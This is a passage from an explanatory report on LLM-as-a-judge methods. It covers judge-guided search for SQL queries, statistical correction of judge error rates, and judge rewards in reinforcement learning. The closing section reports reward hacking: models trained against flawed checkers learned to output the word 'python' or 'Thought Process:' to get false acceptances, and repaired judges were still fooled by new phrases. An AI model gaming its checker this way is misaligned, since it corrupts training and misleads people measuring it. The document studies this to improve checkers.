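| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, program only | 61.5 / 14.3 | 51.7 / 13.0 | 56.0 / 13.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B, with check and result | 65.5 / 21.0 | 62.0 / 24.3 | 62.5 / 22.7 |
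| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with check and result | 67.0 / 22.3 | 67.5 / 25.0 | 66.0 / 22.7 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, with check and result | 70.3 / 23.7 | 68.0 / 26.3 | 67.5 / 21.7 |
| Perfect simulated judge | 71.0 / 27.0 | 76.0 / 32.7 | 76.2 / 29.3 |

On Spider, every judge that was given only the program gave worse results than using no judge. When judges also had the executability check and the program's result, nearly all the combinations beat a single answer, but neither kind of search was significantly better than re-ranking. Iterative correction's lead of about three points on BIRD could be due to chance.

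GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90% discrimination accuracy on Spider with this extra information, but iterative correction scored only half a point higher than re-ranking, and tree search scored one point lower. The 90% figure therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a real judge will work. The simulated judge made mistakes at random, but a real judge may consistently overrate certain kinds of program. A search also produces programs unlike those used to measure the judge's accuracy.

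In the simulations, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other two methods. With real judges on BIRD, it took four to seven minutes per question, about 15 to 23 times as long as re-ranking and 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction.

#### Correct queries that the search threw away

Chen and colleagues examined the 37 Spider questions on which re-ranking with their best judge succeeded but iterative correction with the same judge failed. In 29 of these, the judge had scored a wrong query above a correct one. In 15 of the 29, iterative correction had already found a correct query but replaced it with a later, wrong one that the judge scored higher.

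Iterative correction answered about 272 of the 400 questions correctly, compared with 281 for re-ranking. If iterative correction had kept these 15 correct queries, it would have answered about 287 and beaten re-ranking. Revision found correct queries that re-ranking missed, but the judge lost too many others for iterative correction to come out ahead.

In tree search, if the judge overrates an unfinished program, the search commits to it and may never return to a better one. Tree search lost to re-ranking on 28 Spider questions, and Chen and colleagues attribute 17 of those losses to the judge's scores. In the other 11, the search ended before it found a correct query.

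#### Later searches

Correction loops have since become more useful, as Bohnet and colleagues found when Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own Blocksworld plans. However, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that larger searches guided by a trained judge can do worse than drawing the same number of independent samples. With both types of judge tested, the searches did better when there were few samples, but their advantage shrank and then reversed as the number grew. In one setting, independent sampling overtook the search at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. The gap was wider on harder problems. This is probably because a search abandons every partial solution the judge underrates, while independent samples all run to the end.

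No published study appears to have repeated the comparison by Chen and colleagues with the leading models of 2026 as judges.

### Measuring a model

The correction given earlier turns the share *q* of outputs that a judge accepts into an estimate of the share that is correct. Written with the true negative rate, it is

(q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25, close to those of many judges in the study by Jain and colleagues. If *q*, the share of outputs it marks correct, is 0.897, then the share that are actually correct is 0.147/0.21, or 0.70.

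Such a judge would accept 75% of the outputs of a model that was always wrong and 96% of those of a model that was always right. Because these rates are only 21 percentage points apart, an error of 0.02 in *q* moves the corrected rate by almost 0.10. An error in the judge's measured rates has a similar effect. If the true negative rate were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the corrected rate would be 0.61, and if it were 0.30, the corrected rate would be 0.76.

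#### How many labels it takes

The two rates have to come from outputs that people or a reliable program have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these rates. If the judge has scored a very large number of outputs, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[(1 − θ)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

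where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and correct outputs.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, and about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1. But the example sets *q* to 0.3, which makes the corrected rate zero, so cutting off the impossible negative values shortens the interval. For a generator that is right half the time, the same number of labels gives an interval about 0.18 wide. To reduce the number of labels needed, they start with a small pilot sample and then collect more labels of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

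A test of the method used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction removed most of the judge's bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

Anyone who can label 200 outputs could also skip the judge and report the share that is correct. This works much better when the model is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 96% of correct outputs but rejects only 25% of wrong ones. In that case, labelling 200 of the model's outputs directly gives its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, while using 200 labels to calibrate the judge gives it to within about 18.

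Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If it is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, it has to be right at least 85% of the time when the model succeeds half the time, which is the most favourable case, and about 93% of the time when the model succeeds 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

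#### When one set of rates does not fit every model

The correction works only if the judge's two rates hold for every model it measures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when they do not. Two judges assessed the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to university-level questions. In biology, Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

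| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's, so using the same judge error rates for both models made an already wrong estimate worse. The confidence interval did not reflect this problem. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the estimate was still useless.

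PPI++ takes the average human label for the model being measured and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's pass rates on all outputs and on the labelled ones. The multiple shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, although it overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model, and treating every estimate with caution if the judge's rates differ between models or the judge is weak.

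#### Learning the rates from many judges at once

Jain and colleagues estimated the error rates of their 14 judges together, using the 196 pass rates that the judges gave the 14 generators. They searched for the 14 generator accuracies and 28 judge error rates that best fit these pass rates, while keeping the estimates close to the human labels for some generators.

Without labelled outputs from any generator, the largest error in a generator's estimated accuracy was 15.8 points. With labelled outputs from five generators, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. When a comment was rejected if at least four judges objected, the largest error across the six generators was 2.8 points. Labelling the outputs of the five generators that Jain and colleagues added to an existing dataset took about 200 person-hours.

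The 1.2-point result is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six labelled generators had similar accuracies, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Without using any judges, guessing that each generator's accuracy equalled the average of the other five would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average. A test with generators that varied more in accuracy would better show how much the method adds.

### Rewarding a model in training

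In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method compares each answer with the average score of a group of answers to the same problem. If the checker's mistakes are random, the expected reward is FPR + J for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one, where

J = TPR − FPR.

Subtracting the group's average removes FPR, which leaves a learning signal proportional to *J*. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis that predicts slower learning when *J* is small, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Experiments on code generation matched these predictions.

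Models can learn from very noisy rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so that *J* was 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions. In another study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

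False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same *J*. In the code-generation experiments with *J* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is small when errors are random, but it can be very large when the model can learn to cause a false acceptance.

In one controlled experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". A model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of its arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate one. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Training failed in similar ways when language models were the judges. One judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted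 of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Wrong verdicts that the model can't deliberately trigger are less dangerous. Leaky unit tests raised the reward in training by 8.4 points without changing the model's accuracy on separate tests. False rejections slow learning and can lower the final score, but they don't reward wrong answers.

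A judge's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to whether it is safe to use in training. In one study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a judge with high average accuracy can still have a consistent weakness that the model finds during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the judge's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing the judge with answers designed to fool it.

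Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on maths. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Some of the apparent tolerance for inaccurate judges may therefore be specific to Qwen.

Repairing a judge helps, but it can still have other weaknesses. Researchers trained one judge to reject the phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances across two datasets. A new search then found other phrases that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.
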